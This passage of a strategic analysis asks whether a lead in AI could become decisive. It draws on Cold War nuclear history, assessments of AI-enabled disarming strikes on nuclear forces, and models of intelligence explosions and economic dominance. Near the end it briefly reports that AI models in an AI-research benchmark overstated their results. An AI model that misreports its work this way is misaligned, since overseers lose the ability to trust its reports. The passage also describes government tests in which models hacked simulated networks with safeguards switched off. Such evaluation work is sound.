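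Keir Lieber and Daryl Press extend the argument beyond the Cold War in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They argue that states keep competing because it is hard to build an arsenal that is certain to survive an attack, and better sensors and weapons can remove that certainty. Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) had already described American policy from Truman to the first President Bush as a continuous search for superiority.

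Glaser defends the older theory. He points out that ignoring threats to a country's forces was never part of it, and that the United States remained able to retaliate because it kept bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. He accepts that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than scholars had realized, and that Soviet leaders may have had good reason to worry about the future. But even the Soviet Union could probably never have been disarmed. Its submarines were easiest to find while its land-based missiles were still safe, and Green himself concludes that mutual vulnerability lasted through the Cold War.

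Glaser also doubts that the competition was as rational as Green argues. In the documents Green quotes, American leaders wanted better counterforce weapons but seldom asked how many Soviet warheads would survive an attack, or how the Soviet Union might respond over the ten years it took to deploy a new system. A 1972 analysis did find that improved American missiles might leave only 35 Soviet land-based missiles intact. Green doesn't report whether the analysis also counted the missiles on submarines, which could have devastated the United States by themselves.

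Fiona Cunningham, another contributor to Talmadge and colleagues' roundtable, notes that American leaders never explained how a better arsenal would make the Soviet Union back down if the Soviets could still destroy several American cities. The American advantage may have been technically real but of little use.

If strategy doesn't fully explain the arms race, domestic politics may explain some of it. In a second *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's work, Scott Sagan gives more weight to bureaucracies and Jayita Sarkar to the defence industry. Green replies that the documents show civilian leaders as well as generals repeatedly choosing counterforce. Glaser accepts this and finds the civilians' support puzzling. Whatever the explanation, an industry with contracts to protect has a reason to keep building after its government stops believing it can win, and AI companies would have the same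 reason.

### Whether doubt calmed the competition

Mutual vulnerability didn't end the arms race. The total American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, but the competition shifted to accuracy, MIRVs and submarine hunting.

The Cold War arms race can be interpreted in two ways, with different implications for AI. American and Soviet leaders may have accepted that neither side could win and raced anyway, in which case persuading leaders that an AI lead won't be decisive might achieve little. Or they may never have fully accepted it, in which case the Cold War shows how hard it is to make leaders doubt that they can win, but not how they would act if they did. Green's evidence favours the second interpretation for the Soviet Union, whose leaders feared that their deterrent was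 vulnerable. American leaders are harder to classify, because they seem to have been fairly confident that their own forces would survive but still thought a partial advantage was worth paying for.

The RAND model would predict roughly this for two governments that still saw some value in coming first and didn't trust each other to hold back.

Neither superpower attacked the other, and after the early 1950s preventive war lost most of its appeal in Washington. Fear of retaliation is a very plausible reason. Mutual vulnerability therefore probably made war less likely but had much less effect on peacetime arms racing. Jervis had treated these as separate problems in 1978, and there is no reason to expect the same belief to solve both.

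China offers better support for the theory. For decades it kept a small nuclear force meant only for retaliation and didn't try to match the American or Soviet arsenals. Cunningham writes that its leaders either didn't recognize the benefits of nuclear competition or didn't value them much, and suggests that a book about Chinese strategy might be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*. China's earlier poverty may explain some of this restraint, but not why the force stayed small as the country grew rich. In 2021, however, Talmadge wrote that China appeared to be rapidly expanding its silo-based forces. If China did this because it feared for its deterrent, its earlier restraint had depended on confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. American efforts to find and destroy such weapons could undermine that confidence.

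The dispute over Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative comes closest to showing that a leader's doubts changed policy. Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would try to build a defence against nuclear missiles, partly in space. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed enormous cuts in nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Gorbachev insisted on confining the programme to the laboratory. Soviet scientists had been arguing that their country could defeat such a shield much more cheaply than the United States could build it. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov compared it to a Maginot Line in space and urged Gorbachev to stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to the programme. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and in December the two countries signed a treaty abolishing them.

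Gorbachev had other reasons to want an agreement, including a failing economy, so his scientists' scepticism doesn't fully explain it. But this is the effect one would hope for in AI. The laggard stopped treating the leader's project as a mortal threat, even though the leader still believed in it, and the laggard's doubt rested on a specific, cheap countermeasure.

The history of missile defence also shows that doubt may not last. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty to build George W. Bush's missile shield, and the fear of a disarming strike returned.

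### How far three cases can be trusted

Scholars have used 1914 to test the theory of the security dilemma, but Lieber notes that the theory's main concepts came largely from that case. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against testing a theory on a case that helped inspire it. The theory was bound to fit the account of 1914 that its inventors had read, and it fits less well now that historians have revised that account.

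The selection of cases is also biased towards famous disasters and near-disasters. Generals and inventors have presumably thought many other technologies decisive, but few people study the ones that led to neither a race nor a war. The cases here therefore show that belief in a decisive advantage has sometimes accompanied racing, but not how often it makes states race.

The three cases are also connected. The Soviet bomb programme began as a response to the American monopoly and led to mutual vulnerability, and American strategists in the Cold War often thought about 1914. The belief that Europe had stumbled into war through hasty mobilization may have made leaders more careful, whether or not it was true.

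Other causes also complicate each case. Green points out that fear of retaliation could explain the peace between the nuclear powers, but so could economic interdependence or the existence of only two superpowers. Nuclear weapons may even have created some of the crises they then helped contain. A contributor to *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* doubts that there would have been a crisis over Berlin around 1960 without them, because the United States would hardly have guaranteed a city so deep inside hostile territory.

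The evidence about what leaders believed is uneven too. Green worked with some 20,000 pages of American documents, but Cunningham and others question how well his conclusions apply to other countries. The archives on 1914 are far richer, yet another H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable observes that disinterested scholars still can't agree more than a century later. Historians know much less about how Chinese leaders have reasoned about a rival's technological lead, although that evidence is the most relevant to a race between the United States and China.

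## Strategic assessments: could the leader in AI disarm a nuclear rival?

Fear of retaliation probably helped prevent nuclear war during the Cold War. Belief in a decisive AI lead is largely the belief that the first country to get sufficiently advanced AI would no longer have to fear retaliation. This can't be tested directly until a superintelligence exists, but strategists can work out what a disarming strike would have to achieve, and testers can measure how well current AI breaks into computer networks. On this evidence, a country with well-protected nuclear forces has good reason to doubt that a rival could disarm it, but not enough reason to neglect protecting them.

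### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, predicts that states that have superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't". To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to keep almost all of its rival's weapons from reaching their targets. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and mass-produced interceptors to help do this, and Rendall and colleagues attribute similar ideas to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. AI might also disable the rival's command system, the computers, radio links and people that carry a leader's order to fire.

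The claim is most plausible if AI does all of this at once, because then no single part has to be perfect. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles. Each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, and interceptors stop nine in ten of those the country then fires. Each missile therefore has a 1 in 200 chance of getting through, and there is about a 61 per cent chance that none does. If a cyberattack also keeps half of the surviving missiles on the ground, the chance that none gets through rises to about 78 per cent. The same AI could improve the attacker's sensors, interceptors and malware, so all of the country's protections might weaken at about the same time.

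Even in this example, the attacker runs a 22 per cent risk of at least one nuclear explosion on its own territory.

### Why almost everything has to go right

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they don't make invading North Korea any safer.

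A strike that destroys most of a rival's arsenal can therefore still be a disaster for the attacker. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. If that is right, a disarming strike has to destroy nearly every weapon, and even a small chance of missing each one can make it likely that some survive. The table gives the chance that an attacker destroys every target, assuming that each target is equally likely to be destroyed and that failures are independent.

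| Chance of destroying each target | 20 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

In practice the failures would often be related. One flaw in the attacker's sensors might hide every submarine of a certain type. Related failures make complete success more likely than in the table, but they also make it more likely that much of the force survives. In the extreme case, an attack with a 99 per cent success rate destroys all 300 targets 99 times in 100 and misses all 300 the other time. It would be very hard for an attacker to find out beforehand which sort of failure to expect.

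A small arsenal in a few known places is easier to destroy than a large one on submarines and trucks. Fearon limits his argument to states that have arranged their forces to survive. Governments with badly protected forces could have reason to fear a disarming strike even by a rival using present-day AI.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker would have to simultaneously find and destroy several submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers that might be in the air, and perhaps buried stores of weapons for those bombers. Fearon accepts that AI might be phenomenally good at analysing sensor data. But the attack would still depend on a huge amount of equipment working as intended, and on people or other machines carrying out thousands of steps.

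The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against the real target, and Fearon doesn't see how any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success without such a test. Simulations would help, but they would include many assumptions about the rival's equipment and behaviour, and it would be hard to tell a good simulation from a misleading one. To be 95 per cent confident that something works at least 99 per cent of the time, one needs 299 trials without a failure, and a disarming strike allows only one trial.

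An attacker could test parts of a disarming strike in advance. A navy can follow a rival's submarines for months without firing a shot and check its tracking against other intelligence, much as the US Navy did in the Cold War. Good results would justify more confidence, but the attacker still would not know whether the tracking would continue once the rival suspected an attack and changed its routine, or whether every weapon would arrive at the right moment.

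Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarizes it, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science make it certain that AI cannot combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. To find hidden forces, a computer has to work out which faint signals from satellites, radar, underwater microphones and other sources come from the same object. The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast as sensors and objects are added. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match their readings. Geist adds that a defender can make the problem arbitrarily harder with decoys and other deception, probably with AI's help.

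This argument is stronger against near-certain success than against a high rate of success. Air defence systems already match readings from several sensors by discarding unlikely combinations, and they are useful without solving the hardest version of the problem. A superintelligence would presumably be better at it. It might locate nearly all of a rival's launchers without finding the exact solution, but the attacker would still face the risks in the table. Missing information is a firmer obstacle than a shortage of computing power, because no amount of computation can locate a submarine that leaves no trace any sensor can detect.

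Whether submarines will stay that quiet depends on physics and engineering, and nobody can predict the answer for a future with much better sensors. The defender will have better engineering too, and Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects.

### Stopping the missiles in flight

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to build than a disarming first strike. A country facing better interceptors could use hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight, or a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a warhead part of the way round the Earth before bringing it down. It could vary their paths at random and surround them with cheap decoys. If it feared that an AI might hijack its communications with the missiles, it could set their targets beforehand on isolated computers and never contact them again.

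Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very fast, long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences and withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities before a war. Smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

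The comparison with drugs is imperfect because traffickers can lose a good share of their shipments and still make money, while a government whose agents were caught with a single nuclear bomb in a foreign port might find itself at war. The Ukrainian operation supports both sides of the argument. It shows that a determined state can get weapons past a border, but it also targeted bombers on airfields, which are part of a nuclear force, and Aschenbrenner expects small drones to help destroy such forces.

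Still, Fearon's general point about missile defence is persuasive. The defender has to stop every kind of delivery, including kinds it hasn't thought of, because the other side needs only one that works. Even if an AI could design a nearly perfect missile shield, it would also have to be nearly perfect at inspecting ships, lorries and coastlines.

### Breaking into the command system

A sudden lead in AI might matter soonest through cyberattacks, because malware can be copied at once, whereas sensors and interceptors have to be built in large numbers before they can change the nuclear balance. Current AI systems also provide more evidence on cyberattacks than on any other part of the claim that a leader in AI could disarm a nuclear rival, and these systems have improved very quickly.

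In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version also got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

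The institute then built a much harder company network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168 a run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

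The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The security company Irregular got more mixed results when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

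A government can physically disconnect the most important parts of its nuclear command system from outside networks (an "air gap"), whereas a company has to connect its computers to customers, suppliers and the internet. Fearon thinks these parts must already be isolated to a significant degree. Radio links to submarines and mobile launchers can't be cut off in the same way, but he expects that strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect them.

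Air-gapped systems can still be infected. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached equipment that had no internet connection. But the attackers had time, and partial success was acceptable to them. In a disarming attack, the malware would have to reach many separate systems, remain hidden in all of them, and then work everywhere at once. It would also have to stop people from using any backup, such as another radio or an order received in advance.

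Even a successful attack on communications might give the attacker only hours or days. Fearon points out that cutting a country's command links leaves its weapons intact, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before engineers restored the links. Damage to the weapons themselves could last longer, but the country could eventually repair or replace them. A cyberattack would therefore be most useful as part of a larger strike, and the attacker would still have to find the submarines.

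The 12 successes in 12 tests are also weaker evidence of reliability than they might seem. If every run were an independent trial on exactly the right target, they would justify 95 per cent confidence only that the model succeeds at least 78 per cent of the time. That is very worrying for a company, but a general who needed to stop every missile would want far better odds, and would need them against a system that no outsider has been able to copy accurately.

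Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre largely agree about the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks but emphasize different parts of it. Dave Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November its head, Richard Horne, blamed vulnerabilities that people had "tolerated for far too long" and that AI can now exploit on a huge scale. Horne also said that AI is helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). Neither article reports a matching rise in actual attacks.

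If old, neglected flaws are the main problem, a nuclear command system should be easier to defend than an ordinary company, because a government has the resources to examine a few systems thoroughly and could use AI to do it. A rival's lead in attack tools may also be short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says most assessments suggest that China already has models comparable to the leading American ones in cyber capability, or will have them in slightly less than a year.

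The December result gives planners a sensible reason to check whether AI can disable a nuclear command system, though it doesn't show that it can. A government cannot easily be sure its computers are free of hidden malware, and neither can an attacker. Fearon argues that if both sides fear hidden intrusions, both will be less confident in any complicated military operation, which could make them slightly less willing to start one.

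### Would the limits hold for a superintelligence?

The hardest objection to these assessments is that they judge a superintelligence by what people can imagine. Fearon worries about the opposite mistake, and compares some discussions of AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone assumes the AI would defeat every countermeasure, no policy makes sense. That includes racing, because an AI with unlimited powers would be too dangerous to entrust even to one's own government.

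He therefore looks for things that no intelligence could do, such as sending a signal faster than light. Nor could any intelligence predict which route a general would choose by tossing a coin in a private room, because it would lack the physical information it needed. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon take a similar approach in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND paper on limits set by the laws of physics and by computational complexity, the amount of work a computer must do to solve a problem.

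Even if AI has limits of this kind, they may not protect anyone. An AI that cannot predict the coin might still bribe the general, listen in on his order, or guard both routes. Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, though he thinks a country in that position would have bigger problems than its nuclear deterrent.

In an essay carried by the SSC Podcast (2025), Scott Alexander illustrated how hard it is to predict what a more intelligent adversary could do. A chimpanzee might feel safe from humans at the top of a tree because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Rendall and colleagues make a similar comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also criticize Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because nobody can properly conceive of it. They observe that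 viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

That is right, but it isn't a reason to think disarmament is likely. People can fail to imagine new ways of hiding things as well as new ways of finding them. The chimpanzee in the tree also has no helicopter of its own, while a state a year behind in AI might have a system that would have looked superhuman a year earlier. The analogy best fits a country so far behind that it can no longer understand what its rival is doing.

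A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* distinguishes what such an AI could never do from how far it might exceed humans. The commenter imagines an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each running at 100 times human speed. It would not know everything, but it could still be far more capable than any existing government.

Fearon's argument is therefore strongest for AI somewhat more capable than today's, and it gradually weakens as AI becomes more powerful. His arguments about randomization and missing information weaken the least. The arguments about engineering difficulty depend on how much engineering a superintelligence could do, and how quickly.

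### Slow countermeasures and partial success

Many of the countermeasures would take years. A navy might need a decade to design and build a new class of submarine, and even replacing insecure computers throughout a command system could be slow. Fearon acknowledges that a state's response would depend on its politics and organizations. If AI progress sped up sharply, a country might know how to restore its deterrent but be unable to do it in time.

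The attacker would face delays too. It would have to build factories, produce working sensors and interceptors, and train its forces to use them. Fearon expects these steps to require thousands of decisions among people with conflicting interests, which intelligence alone doesn't settle. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would build the factories. Whether the defender could respond in time probably depends on which countermeasures it needs. A government can send more submarines to sea or disperse its mobile launchers within days, well before a rival could build a global network of new sensors. It may have less warning of a cyberattack.

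A government could therefore accept most of Fearon's argument and expect to be safe in ten years, but still worry about the next two.

Partial success also matters. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 weapons from 50 to 95 per cent. The chance of destroying all of them is still below 1 per cent, but the number expected to survive falls from 50 to 5. No sane leader would start a war in peacetime on those odds, but one who thought that a nuclear war was about to begin anyway might much prefer to face 5 weapons than 50.

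Fearon thinks better odds would be unlikely to tempt a leader into a planned attack, and that reciprocal fear in a crisis is the more realistic danger. So the case against a perfect disarming strike doesn't remove the crisis problem Schelling described. But it weakens the argument for racing, since a state that comes second would keep some ability to retaliate and have time to improve it.

### What the leader could gain in a conventional war

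A state with better AI could still win battles that didn't threaten a nuclear rival's survival. But Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research centre Perry World House, argues that in these battles too, being first would be less of an advantage than most people expect.

One reason is that unpredictability is an advantage in war. If a commander decides by a coin toss which of two roads to defend, even a perfect strategist will guess wrong half the time. Germany defeated France in 1940, but Weisiger points out that French and British generals might have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. Even the best plan an AGI could have found for Germany would have been a gamble. A new military AI might also have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find and exploit.

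Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and even netting. Weisiger expects armies to respond to AGI in the same way and to destroy so much equipment that the side with the better AI would need constant resupply. Its advantage would then depend partly on how fast its factories could replace its losses.

Fearon expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones. He notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

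Weisiger's argument about nuclear war is weaker than his argument about conventional war. He says that rational leaders would almost never attempt a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. People who believe in a decisive lead expect AI to end those conditions, so this part of his paper mostly states the conclusion he needs to prove. His battlefield evidence is better, and it suggests that a state would struggle to turn an AI lead into quick victories even where nuclear weapons played no part.

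Nuclear weapons would also limit what a state could gain from those victories. Fearon compares conflict between conventional powers to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state with the better army can lose the auction if its rival cares more about the outcome. AI could help the United States or China in a fight over Taiwan without letting either dictate terms to the other.

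### Making a disarming strike less believable

Fearon suggests many things a country can do if it fears for its deterrent. Some of these would worry its rival much more than others would.

| Measure | How it would help | What the rival would see |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter air gaps, printed codes and backup communications | Fewer ways for malware to reach the weapons | Very little |
| More decoys and mobile launchers | More objects for sensors to sort through | What looks like a larger arsenal |
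| More submarines at sea or bombers in the air | Fewer weapons in known places | Forces that seem ready to attack |
| Hypersonic or orbital weapons | Ways round a missile defence | Weapons that could arrive with less warning |
| Missiles that need no contact after launch | No communications for an AI to hijack | Weapons that nobody can recall |
| Bombs on the seabed, in orbit or inside the rival's country | Retaliation without missiles | If it found them, preparations for a surprise attack |

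The best measures protect a country's weapons without making them more useful for striking first. In a 1990 joint statement cited by Katzke and Futerman, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems". Better air gaps fit that description well, as do decoys if the rival can be persuaded that they are decoys. Hypersonic weapons fit it poorly because, even if a government bought them only to get past a future missile shield, its rival would have to plan for the possibility that it would use them to strike first.

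Fearon also relays a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, if AI makes the oceans transparent. Enemy ships could not follow them there, and a rival would have little reason to see this as a threat. But a lake is a much smaller area to search than an ocean, and Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep.

Hidden forces deter a rival only if the rival knows enough about them. A country might announce that it uses decoys and randomizes its patrol routes, while keeping the routes and the decoys' locations secret. It could also publish some evidence that its command system had withstood attacks by its own best AI. It can run such tests much better than its rival can, because it has the real system and can test again after fixing whatever fails. Outsiders might doubt the published results, but they could not easily assume that an attack would work.

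Secrecy is much harder to reconcile with deterrence if the country has smuggled bombs into its rival's cities. While the bombs stay secret, they do nothing to discourage an attack, but revealing them might start the war they were meant to prevent.

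## Measurements: could a lead in AI become permanent?

A country whose submarines are safe from a disarming strike could still fall further behind its rival in AI every year. People who expect this usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop of AI improving AI that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. They think the country that entered the loop first would pull away until nobody could catch it.

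No country has yet gained a permanent lead in AI, so nobody can measure one. Researchers can instead measure how much AI research is already automated, how far Chinese models trail American ones, and how many chips each country has. By the last two measures, the United States is several months ahead in models and has a much larger lead in computing power. Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier since 2023, but that is weak evidence that China could keep up during an intelligence explosion.

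### How six months could become a huge gap

Suppose two states are six months apart in AI, and each state's AI doubles in capability every year. The leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's, and that ratio stays constant as long as both keep doubling at that rate.

Now suppose that AI can take over AI research once its capability reaches a certain level, and that its capability then doubles every month. The table counts from the day the leader reaches that level and sets the level at 1.

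| Months since the leader automated research | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 64 |
| 18, if progress stops at 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |

*The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay on countries that adopt AI late, compares this effect to a descent in the Tour de France. Riders who pedal equally hard still spread out, because the slope turns a fixed gap in time into a growing gap in distance.

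The follower in the table is never more than six months behind, and it catches up if progress levels off. The leader therefore has a period of great superiority, which it has to use to make its lead last. It might sabotage the follower's project or buy up the chips the follower needs. It might try to disarm the follower, though that could be very hard even with much better AI. The lead could also last if progress levels off at a higher point for the country with more computing power.

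It is also unclear what being 64 times as capable would mean. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even people who agree on which of two AI systems is more intelligent have no agreed way to put numbers on the difference. For example, chess programs have improved steadily on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

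### How quickly AI could build its successor

Models of an intelligence explosion often assume that the speed of progress depends on the AI's current capability *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

When *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between two states on the same path never changes. When *r* is above 1, capability goes to infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects this to happen literally, but the equation might describe progress well for a while. This case also favours a leader most. If *r* is 2, a leader with a six-month lead is 1.5 times as capable as its rival when it is 12 months from that date, and 7 times as capable when it is one month away.

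In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a scenario in which computer speed doubles in two years and AI running on the faster computers then takes over the research. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the times keep halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord thinks this kind of growth is harder to achieve than the equation suggests, because AI improves in steps. He calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time. If the *n*th trip takes *T*ₙ and adds Δ*A*ₙ to capability, then capability goes to infinity by a definite date only if

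- the *T*ₙ add up to a finite total, and
- the Δ*A*ₙ add up to an infinite one.

If every trip around the loop takes at least a week, at most about 52 fit in a year, and 52 finite gains can't produce an infinite one. A loop whose *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years never produces this runaway growth, however large the gains, but shortening the *n*th trip to 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years is enough to produce it, even if the gains shrink as 1/*n*.

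Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, and improving how developers train a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains from doing only that to run out quickly. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced human researchers, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off. The table shows a crude version of this pattern.

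The advantage a six-month lead gives also depends on how long each generation of AI takes to build. If each generation is 20 per cent better than the last and takes six months, the leader is 20 per cent ahead. If each takes a week, the leader is 26 generations ahead, and its AI is more than 100 times as capable.

In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord calls an intelligence explosion from self-improvement credible but unlikely. Even without one, a lead could become much more valuable. If AI made research ten times faster and did nothing else, a leader six months ahead would soon be five years ahead at today's pace of research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, adds that improvement over a few generations doesn't imply lasting acceleration. A large gain in one generation may not make the next arrive any sooner, and checking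 that each new system works may take more resources.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A leader might also become dominant through economic growth, without threatening anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. AGI might change this by letting a country use its output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output. If growth sped up as an economy got larger, the largest economy would grow fastest and could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output.

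Trade makes a permanent lead harder to achieve. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all the other countries traded with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. To prevent this, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

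Copying is a bigger obstacle, and Forethought is least sure about this part of its argument. To prevent it, the US government would have to stop American companies from selling AI services and new machines abroad. Those companies would strongly want to sell, since most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. German engineers, for example, would follow an American AI's instructions to build the new robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

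If that is right, nobody would gain this kind of dominance by accident, which should reassure a rival. But Forethought also describes export controls on AI chips as an early step toward such dominance. A Chinese official who took the argument seriously could easily see controls that Washington considers defensive as the start of a bid for permanent dominance.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models copying and feedback together. A leader starts with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Copying then erodes the lead, while feedback widens it. For example, wider use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulated races lasting 20 years each, drawing the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges.

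In about 20 per cent of the races, the lead was the kind that fades, and the length of the head start had almost no effect on that share. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap was the kind that widens on its own, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average.

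These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the unknown quantities, so they are not probabilities. One of those quantities is the rate at which a technology gap widens or narrows by itself, which Sytsma drew evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5 a year. That range built an intelligence explosion, as the model defines it, into more than three-fifths of the races. Of the roughly 1,500 races without one, only 82, or about one in twenty, ended in a hundredfold gap. A reader who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively can therefore accept the model and still expect overwhelming dominance to be rare.

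The exceptions came mostly from leaders that spent their extra income on hardware. A lead can also compound through use alone. A lead in technology and a lead in use that each fade at 20 per cent a year will still grow if each adds to the other at more than 20 per cent a year and there is enough hardware.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In races with an intelligence explosion, even the harshest measures, which restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research, prevented a hundredfold gap only 12 per cent of the time. They worked much better in races without one. A follower that expected an explosion would therefore want to act early, for the same reason that a declining state in Powell's model attacks before the balance shifts. But it would have more time than the six-month example suggests, because even with an explosion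 the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic, a leading AI company, estimated in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The share had been below 1 per cent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

That is a very fast rise, but the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would finish ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come near the end, when AI took over the last few tasks that still needed people. This calculation may understate AI's effect,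 because AI can also run experiments that people wouldn't have time for.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested something closer to judgement. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, and had the same coding agent run the experiments each chose. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. AI models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

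At that pace, a rival whose models were six months behind would have a quarter of Claude's efficiency, or a little under 60 per cent of that of the best human attempt. The leader could improve its research by letting AI choose the experiments, while the rival would still do better to rely on its best people. A short lead can therefore matter a lot around the time AI overtakes human researchers, even if it mattered little before.

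Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reported less impressive results. It tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and did not fully solve the task.

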